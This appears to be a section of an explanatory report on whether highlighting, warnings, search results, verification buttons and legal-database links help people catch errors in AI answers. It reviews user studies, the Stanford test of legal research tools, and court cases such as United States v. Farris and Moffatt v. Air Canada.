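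Highlighting can also show what supports an answer instead of what is uncertain. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the facts in their answers that came from the question. The marks helped people under time pressure recognise correct answers, but also tended to make people think wrong answers were right. A model can quote every fact correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, and the highlighted facts make that conclusion look well founded.

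### When highlighting beats a label on the whole answer

None of the experiments directly compared whole-answer labels with highlighting on the same answers while letting people check them. Do and colleagues left a whole-answer score out of their designs because programmers in an earlier study had found one hard to interpret and no help in locating errors. A simple calculation shows why such a score can be unhelpful for long answers.

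Suppose an answer makes ten statements, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A perfectly calibrated label for the whole answer would therefore show about 35% confidence, even though on average nine of the ten statements are right. A reader who thought this meant only 35% of the answer was right might discard it all, and a careful reader would have to check all ten statements.

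Suppose each answer contains ten statements, one of them wrong on average, and a program highlights 80% of wrong statements and 10% of right ones. It would highlight an average of 1.7 statements per answer. A reader who checked only those would see 80% of the errors. Checking the same number of statements at random would expose only 17%.

Highlighting should therefore work better than a label when an answer contains several distinct facts, the highlights usually fall on the incorrect ones, and the user can check them quickly. The car comparison met all three conditions, while the logic questions had no checkable facts to highlight and gave users no way to verify them.

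A label on the whole answer makes more sense when no particular phrase is at fault. If a search misses the exception for part-time staff in a leave policy, every sentence in the answer may be correct and fully supported, so there is nothing to highlight. A note that the search found little relevant material would at least warn the reader that something could be missing. It would be more useful if it named what the system had searched, because the reader could then look somewhere else.

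## Warnings and fact-checking tools placed beside the answer

A colour or a percentage can show readers that something may be wrong, but a written warning can also describe the suspected error. Most chatbots show a much vaguer standing disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In a small experiment with a RAG assistant for history students, Zhu and colleagues compared this kind of disclaimer with warnings about specific errors.

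### A history quiz with three kinds of warning

The proposed system checks both the retrieved text and the model's answer. Checking the retrieved text matters in history because textbooks can reflect the biases of the time and place in which they were written. If either check finds a problem, the system writes a warning about the problem and shows it to the student.

A warning should direct readers differently depending on whether the problem is in the model's answer or in the source. If a textbook says the Louisiana Purchase cost $15 million and the model writes $50 million, the warning should tell the student to compare the price with the passage. But if the passage comes from an old textbook that describes the settlement of the West without mentioning the people who already lived there, rereading it won't help, so the warning should tell the student to find another account.

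Zhu and colleagues don't explain how the checks detect problems or report how often the checks are right. For the experiment, they wrote 18 questions about an excerpt from a US history textbook and had GPT-4 produce six correct answers, six with small factual changes or biased wording, and six with errors meant to be obvious. All the errors were in the answers, so the experiment did not test the check on retrieved text.

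Eighteen Stanford undergraduates aged 20 to 23 took the quiz. They typed in each question, read the response and rated its accuracy. One group saw no warning, another saw a standard disclaimer, and the third saw tailored warnings. Judging from the percentages, each group had six students. The table shows the share of ratings that were correct.

| | No warning | Disclaimer | Tailored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
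| Correct answers | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Answers with small errors | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Answers with obvious errors | 56% | 69% | 81% |

Across both kinds of error, students caught 60% of the wrong answers with no warning, 75% with the disclaimer and 85% with tailored warnings. According to the longer version of Zhu and colleagues' paper, tailored warnings did significantly better than either alternative, but chance could explain the difference between the disclaimer and no warning (*p* = 0.22).

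Zhu and colleagues call the study a pilot and its findings preliminary. Each percentage in the table is based on only 36 judgements. Without a warning, students typically caught seven of the 12 wrong answers. One student who knew the period well and caught all 12 would raise a group's score by about seven points.

Every group did worse on the obvious errors than on the small ones. Each question had only one version of its answer, so the obvious errors may have been in the answers to harder questions.

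It is also unclear whether tailored warnings appeared only on wrong answers. If they did, a student could have done well by distrusting any answer with a warning, without reading the warning itself. A better comparison would put a generic warning, such as "This answer may be wrong", on the same answers that received tailored warnings.

A real check would also miss some errors. Suppose it flags 80% of them, and readers catch 85% of flagged errors and 60% of unflagged ones, as in the experiment. They would then catch 80% of all errors. But readers who are used to warnings may assume that an answer without one is correct. If that cut their catch rate on unflagged errors to 40%, they would catch 76% overall, hardly more than with a plain disclaimer.

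The warnings also caused some confusion. One participant said, "The warning messages confuse me. I just want the correct answer." Students found the assistant easiest to use with no warnings and hardest with the disclaimer. But those who saw tailored warnings trusted the model most, by 0.67 points on a five-point scale. They may have given it credit for admitting its mistakes, though six students are too few to establish this.

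### Sharper judgement or general doubt

People who see a warning may catch more errors because they judge answers better, or only because they reject more answers, whether right or wrong. To tell these effects apart, studies need to measure both *hits*, the share of wrong answers that people judge wrong, and *false alarms*, here the share of correct answers that people judge wrong. Better judgement raises hits without raising false alarms, while general doubt raises both.

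*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) measured this in an earlier and much larger experiment with 419 US adults. Each participant rated 18 GPT-3.5 answers to general-knowledge questions. Six were correct, six slightly wrong and six badly wrong. For Napoleon's height, for example, the correct answer was 5 feet 6.5 inches, the slightly wrong one 5 feet 4, and the badly wrong one 7 feet 2.

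About half the participants saw this warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". A rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as judging the answer wrong, and a 3 counted as being unsure. The first two columns of this table come from the published results, and the last is a calculation of what general doubt alone would have produced.

| | No warning | Warning | General doubt alone |
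|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged wrong (hits) | 37% | 45% | 45% |
| Correct answers judged wrong (false alarms) | 9% | 8% | 12% |

The calculation uses a standard measure of how well people tell two things apart, called *d′* ("d prime"):

*d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)*

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0. Someone who judges correct and wrong answers alike has a *d′* of 0. In this experiment, *d′* was about 1.0 without the warning and 1.3 with it. If people had only become more suspicious, *d′* would have stayed at about 1.0, and false alarms would have risen to about 12% with the same rise in hits.

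The warning therefore seems to have improved people's judgement, whereas the red marks on uncertain words in the logic questions made people less willing to follow any advice, right or wrong.

The practical benefit was small, though. Hits rose from 25% to 32% on slightly wrong answers and from 48% to 57% on badly wrong ones, but part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have been unsure. The share of slightly wrong answers that people accepted fell only from 50% to 46%, and the share of badly wrong ones from 27% to 23%. The warning did not significantly change how often people chose to share an answer.

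A warning on every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong, so the improvement must have come from people's own knowledge and attention. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been better than most people at spotting falsehoods. The task also asked participants to rate accuracy, which few people do when they use a chatbot. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine may read the answer just as carefully and still have no way to tell that the dose is wrong.

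### Search results beside the answer

That person needs information from outside the answer. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web search results would help. Its 560 US participants each rated nine answers, three of each kind, from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for each question. The third got a search bar containing a query they could edit, and had to run the search and upload a screenshot of the results.

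| Average rating out of 5 | Answer only | With three results | With own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy of slightly wrong answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy of badly wrong answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Overall opinion of the model | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Both kinds of search also improved discernment, lowering the ratings of wrong answers but not of correct ones. The gap in ratings between correct and slightly wrong answers was 0.32 points with no search results, 0.62 with the ready-made results and 0.74 with people's own searches. The disclaimer in the 2024 experiment had widened the same gap by only about 0.2 points. The experiments used different models and participants, but the comparison suggests that evidence helps more than a reminder to be careful.

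Even so, people who had search results rated slightly wrong answers at about 3.4, on the accurate side of the scale. About nine in ten sets of results included a correct answer, so poor results can't explain most of this. Some people probably saw that the results agreed with the general point and didn't check the detail that the model had changed.

Only people who ran their own search gave correct answers higher ratings. They were also more confident in their ratings, averaging 4.32 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for people given ready-made results and 3.91 for those with none. The ready-made results and the ones people found themselves were about equally relevant and correct, so their quality doesn't explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people distrust evidence an AI offers in its own favour, but say that the finding needs replication.

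The search results also lowered people's opinion of the model, which was reasonable because two-thirds of the answers were wrong. A company that chose features by user satisfaction might therefore remove the search results, even though they helped people recognise errors.

The experiment required people to search, so it shows what searching can achieve but not how many people would search by choice. It also used questions for which Google mostly returned good results. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who searched and found misinformation sometimes made worse decisions than they would have made without searching.

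### A button for checking health advice

A second experiment, in Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, did give some people the choice. Its 477 participants used an AI health assistant that gave them misinformation. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the assistant claimed in one case that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

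The experiment was preregistered and had eight groups. Half the participants got a highly conversational assistant and half a less conversational one. Within each half, there were four versions of the checking tool:

- no tool
- a visible cue, but no way to check
- a check that participants had to make before continuing
- a check that they could make or skip

According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the answers were scripted. The conversational version added greetings and small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat, and displayed replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing.

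People trusted the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the style weakening people's belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. The style did not make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective. A friendly tone can therefore undermine a warning without making the answer seem better supported.

The cue alone made little difference to trust. People who did the check found the information much less credible, but only 61 of the 122 who were given the choice did it. That rate is still far higher than the 1% of visits in which people click a link in Google's AI summaries, and about twice the rate in the experiment on links. However, participants knew they were testing a new assistant, and the choice came up as a step in the task.

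Accounts of the cue differ. McVerry describes an icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes a button labeled "check this information" that did nothing. The result is evidence against small disclaimers if the cue was an icon, but it shows only that a tool has to work if the cue was a button that did nothing.

Requiring people to check an answer reduces their belief in false health claims more than offering the check does. But every participant received misinformation, so the experiment could not measure how often checking led people to reject correct advice. A check that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. A fair test would include correct advice as well.

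A compulsory check also takes time on every answer, including the correct ones. This may be worthwhile for a question about cancer treatment but not for one about a recipe, and people who have to click through dozens of checks a day may stop reading them. The doctors in the CORA study judged every citation before continuing, and some still changed right answers to wrong ones.

### Telling the reader where to look

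A disclaimer shown on every answer does not help users find the wrong ones. If 5% of a system's answers are wrong, an answer with the disclaimer still has a 5% chance of being wrong. A warning shown only on suspect answers can direct users to those most worth checking, even if many of the warnings are false alarms. Highlighting can do the same for parts of a single answer.

A selective warning can still leave the reader with a lot of work. If it flags a possible error somewhere in a ten-sentence answer, the reader has to check all ten sentences. If it flags a specific claim, such as the price of the Louisiana Purchase, and links to the relevant passage, the reader has only one comparison to make. False alarms are also quick to dismiss, because a reader who sees that the prices match can move on.

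However, a user who checks the price after a precise warning may assume that the rest of the answer is correct, even if it contains an error that the program missed. The wording should therefore make clear what the program checked. "The price differs from the textbook" is better than "We found one error", which implies that there are no others.

A specific warning also needs a sound basis. A program can check a price against a retrieved passage, but it can't identify a passage that the search missed. In that case, it may only be able to warn that the search found little. Labels that give only a confidence level don't show readers where to look, which may be one reason they changed people's judgements so little.

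It is not yet known whether the wording of a warning matters as much as its timing. Zhu and colleagues compared a standard disclaimer with a tailored warning, which differed in content and possibly also in when it appeared. Testing wording and timing separately would help developers, because writing a reliable explanation of an error is harder than detecting that something is wrong.

### Whether repeated warnings lose their effect

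People tend to respond less to a signal they see repeatedly, which psychologists call *habituation*. A standing disclaimer seems especially prone to this because it looks the same on every answer and requires no response. But none of these experiments measured whether its effect fades.

In the 2024 experiment, participants saw the same warning 18 times, but the published results are averages across all 18 answers. Since the answers appeared in random order, comparing the first six with the last six would give a simple test of short-term habituation. That test would cover only about 13 minutes, while many people see a chatbot's disclaimer every day for months. Zhu and colleagues leave the effects of repeated exposure to future research.

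People may overlook a label even the first time it appears. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which only about 42% of people who read a short nutrition text labelled as AI-written reported seeing any mention of a source. The label concerned who wrote the text, not whether it contained errors, but a small disclaimer about errors could easily go unnoticed in the same way.

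The closest long-term evidence comes from a study of conversations with an AI rather than warnings. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged over a month whether news items were real or fake. Discussing the items with an AI improved their performance by 21% on average, but by the fourth week their unassisted performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. People who rely on warnings might similarly become worse at spotting unflagged errors, though the study did not test this.

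Habituation also differs from a reasonable loss of trust. Someone who no longer notices a warning might notice it again if its appearance changed, but a brighter colour won't help someone who has checked 20 warnings and learned from 18 false alarms that the warnings are poor. A useful trial would run for several weeks, plant a few known errors among mostly correct answers, and record both whether people noticed each warning and whether they checked it, so that developers could tell whether to change the display or make the detector more accurate.

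## Legal research tools: guardrails where professionals must check

Professional rules in the United States hold lawyers responsible for what they file, whatever tool they used, which gives them a reason to check AI answers that most chatbot users lack. Lawyers also know how to read the sources, and the main legal research tools link to those sources. Guardrails that rely on the reader should therefore be at least as likely to work for lawyers as for any other group of users.

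### Closed collections, linked cases and good-law markers

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated legal research in the United States. Their AI tools search closed collections instead of the open web. Lexis+ AI, launched in October 2023, draws on LexisNexis's cases, statutes and commentary. AI-Assisted Research, which Thomson Reuters added to its Westlaw service a month later, draws on a similar collection. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, is limited to about 90,000 guides and other practical resources that the company's lawyers maintain.

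A closed collection keeps out hoaxes such as the invented hot-dog championship, but it still contains a lot of law that no longer applies, because overruled cases stay in the database.

The tools also link each cited case to its full text. Jeff Pfeifer of LexisNexis said in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation against its own data. A link therefore shows that the case exists, but not that it supports the sentence beside it.

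Finally, both companies run a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. LexisNexis's is Shepard's, and Thomson Reuters's is KeyCite. A red flag in KeyCite means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, but it may still be good law on the point the lawyer needs.

### How the Stanford study graded answers

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test:

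- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers
- 70 questions whose answers depend on the place or date, such as those on which federal appeals courts disagree
- 30 questions of simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels

They graded every answer by hand. The table shows how they would grade five answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

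| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that recognised the right | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated, because the source does not support the claim |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| No | Hallucinated, because the claim is false |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |

This standard is stricter than the one support checkers use, because Magesh and colleagues also failed answers that relied on an overruled case or one from the wrong jurisdiction. They were more lenient about completeness, accepting correct answers that only partly addressed the question. A fourth person, grading only from the written instructions, agreed with the original overall grade on 85% of 48 sampled answers.

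### Error rates in 2024

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | About 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, among answers that were not incomplete (calculated) | 21% | 44% | About 45% |
| Average length, excluding refusals | 219 words | 350 words | 175 words |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall hallucination rate only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. When it gave a complete answer, it was wrong or badly sourced nearly half the time.

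Westlaw's longer answers gave it more chances to make a mistake. If errors were spread evenly across the words, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its error rate from 17% to about 26%. Length might explain about half of the gap between the two tools, but lawyers would still have to check the extra text.

### What a lawyer could discover from the links and markers

Anyone who read the cited case could have seen many of the errors. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled it. Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognising players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The court had only been describing an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant.

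Good-law markers can also mislead. In a trial run before the main test, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the standard for reviewing abortion laws. It gave the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and cited a different case that described *Casey*. No court had overturned that other case, so it carried a positive Shepard's symbol, which was correct for that case but gave false reassurance that the *Casey* standard still applied.

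In Westlaw's tool, the red flags on overruled cases may even have led the system to hide evidence of errors. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly found uncited statements that came from overruled cases. They suspect that the system wrote the answer first, then added citations but left out any case with a red flag, so the claim remained without its source. It would be safer to delete the claim too, or to show the case with its flag so that a lawyer knows what to check.

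Reading the cited cases would probably help more with Westlaw's errors than with those of Lexis+ AI. About 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers involved a reasoning error, such as misreading a passage, which a careful reader can often find. For Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval contributed to 47% of hallucinated answers, inapplicable authority to 38%, and reasoning errors to 28%. An answer could have several causes, and the researchers had to infer them from the lists of retrieved documents. A lawyer usually has to run another search to discover that a better case exists, and this takes up some of the time the tool saved.

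### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, a preprint released in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Critics quoted in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the study had tested the wrong product. One of the preprint's examples was a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, when she had joined the majority. Practical Law's tool accepted the false premise. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, put the same question to Westlaw's tool, which corrected the premise.

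Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. The company then granted access, and the researchers added the results. As the critics would have expected, Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Practical Law's, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

LexisNexis objected to the definition of a hallucination. Pfeifer noted that the researchers had taken a "wider position" on what counts as one, and defended the company's claim about linked citations. Magesh and colleagues argue that on the narrow definition, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be free of hallucinations. The wider definition is more useful to lawyers, because a case they cite must support their point as well as exist.

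Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, objected in a reply on the company's blog that the study included kinds of question customers rarely or never ask. He wrote that Thomson Reuters had measured accuracy of about 90% on the kinds they do ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates do not estimate how often errors occur in ordinary use. They chose difficult questions deliberately, and only the companies know what customers type.

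Both figures could therefore be right. But unusual questions can't explain all of the difference, because the tools did better on questions with a false premise, which are probably the least like everyday work, than on general research.

Dahn also claimed that lawyers can typically identify wrong answers quickly with the listed references and KeyCite. This is the most important claim in the dispute for judging the guardrails, but neither side tested it. The researchers graded the tools' answers without observing any lawyers, and Thomson Reuters' accuracy figure doesn't measure how many errors its customers catch.

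### The rates are out of date

LexisNexis released a new version of its system in late April 2024, before the study was public. As LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out, the tests also predate the companies' newer assistants, LexisNexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel Legal (August 2025). The underlying models have improved greatly since then. Yet in June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the old figures of 17% to 33% as the rates at which legal research systems hallucinate.

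There seems to be no independent error rate for the current assistants. Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, published a benchmark of legal research tools in 2025, but Vaquill, which sells a rival product, reports that Westlaw declined to take part and Lexis withdrew. Vaquill has an interest in making its competitors look evasive, so its account needs confirmation. Vaquill also describes newer features for checking whether cases are still good law, including a Shepard's agent that checks citations. Such an agent could fix the problem with overruled cases, but a description of the feature doesn't show that it does.

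### A trial with law students

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, measured finished work instead of raw answers. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan Law School's magazine, 127 law students at Michigan and Minnesota each completed six tasks, such as writing a client email, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering but had no legal database. The researchers randomly assigned the tasks to these three conditions.

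Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity by a statistically significant 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. The first version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported the productivity gains separately, as 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. An earlier trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly.

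The tools differed more in how much they hallucinated. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but submitted some hallucinated material. Students using Vincent AI submitted about as much hallucinated material as students working without AI.

This is encouraging for retrieval because it concerns errors that remained after a person had worked on the text. But as with Scout, the assistant at Duke, the finished work doesn't show whether the tool made few errors or its users caught many. To find out, the researchers would need to compare each tool's output with what the student submitted.

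The trial also compared two products that differed in their models as well as in retrieval and links. A trial that gave everyone the same model, but gave source links to only half, would isolate the effect of the links. The o1-preview result shows that students producing legal work missed some invented material that they could have checked.

A later randomised trial with about 100 students used newer tools. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and that using it early on did not reduce students' later understanding of the legal principles. Understanding the law should help a lawyer notice a wrong answer, but these results do not measure whether students caught errors.

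### Why court records give no error rate

Some errors that nobody catches end up in court filings. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about filings containing AI-generated falsehoods, usually invented citations. One of the earliest is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023, in which a lawyer using ChatGPT cited ten invented cases.

The list has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Vaquill put it at 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

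A threefold rise in less than ten months doesn't mean that AI tools or lawyers became three times as careless. The total depends on several things:

*decisions listed = filings written with AI × share still containing invented material × share in which someone notices × share that lead to a written decision × share of those that the database finds*

More people now use AI to write filings, and judges and opposing lawyers know to look for invented cases. Either change could have raised the number of recorded cases. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin's caution that his database does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations or AI use in court. A lawyer who finds an invented case and deletes it before filing never appears in the database, so the records can't show how often checking works.

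The list also mixes lawyers with people representing themselves, who may have neither legal training nor a subscription to a legal database. Partly for this reason, an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society covered only lawyers in the United States. New cases made its sample out of date almost immediately.

Where possible, Charlotin records which AI tool was used in each case. Even a complete count by tool would not show which tools are safer, because nobody knows how many filings each one was used for. ChatGPT could appear more often than CoCounsel because more people use it.

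### Invented cases and invented quotations

An invented case is easy to check for. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, looked up "Berg v. Knox Cnty." and found nothing under its Westlaw number. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the only document on Westlaw citing such a Sixth Circuit decision was the offending party's own brief. Someone who searched for the name and glanced at the results might have taken that brief as confirmation that the case existed.

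A few weeks later, in *United States v. Farris* (6th Cir. 2026), the same court dealt with a court-appointed lawyer who had used a legal tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel. The lawyer had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, which drafted a brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Every authority they questioned existed, but three of the quotations were made up. The brief also said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in one earlier case, when the court had upheld it, and gave the wrong reason for the court's decision to overturn a longer sentence in another. The lawyer, who had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice, admitted that AI had produced the errors and that he had not checked the draft properly.

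A legal database's guardrails offer limited protection against such errors. A link would have confirmed that the cases existed, and a good-law marker would have shown how later courts treated them, but neither would have shown whether the brief described them correctly. A simple hard check could have caught the false quotations by searching for each one in its cited source, much as GSK's program matched drug names in two texts. Catching the misstated outcomes would have required a person, or a program that compares meanings, to read the opinions.

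The Sixth Circuit held that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer, and that the duty to verify applies even to tools from trusted legal providers. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. The client had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

This case shows that a duty to check, long experience and access to the sources don't always prevent such errors, though one case can't show how often legal tools cause them. Research on deference to machines may help explain why these safeguards fail. Scientific American describes a simulated drone mission in which people classified images as civilians or enemy fighters, then received feedback from a robot. Although the feedback was random, people reversed their judgement in most cases where the robot disagreed. The effect may be weaker when reviewing a brief,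 which allows far more time for thought.

### When the reader has no duty to check

A Canadian small-claims case shows that customers are in a different position from professionals who must check. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel.

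The answer therefore linked to a correct and authoritative source that contradicted it. Air Canada pointed to the link when it refused the refund, and later argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its site. The tribunal rejected this argument because it saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not, or have to check one against the other. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

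The airline gave no details of how its chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model or retrieval. The airline also failed to supply the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might do better in another case. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, because the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site.

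In both *Farris* and *Moffatt*, responsibility for checking an AI's answer fell on the party that presented it to someone else. The lawyer in *Farris* submitted CoCounsel's text to a court, and Air Canada gave a customer its chatbot's answer. Neither decision settles whether a lawyer misled by a research tool could recover anything from its vendor. Magesh and colleagues suggest that vendors who overstate their tools' reliability may face false advertising claims.

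When a company's public chatbot gives a wrong answer, a link to the right page may therefore not be enough. Air Canada was much better placed than Moffatt to find the contradiction, because it controlled both texts and could have compared them before any customer asked. An automatic check of whether the linked page supported the answer might have caught this error, which would also have helped customers who never opened the link.
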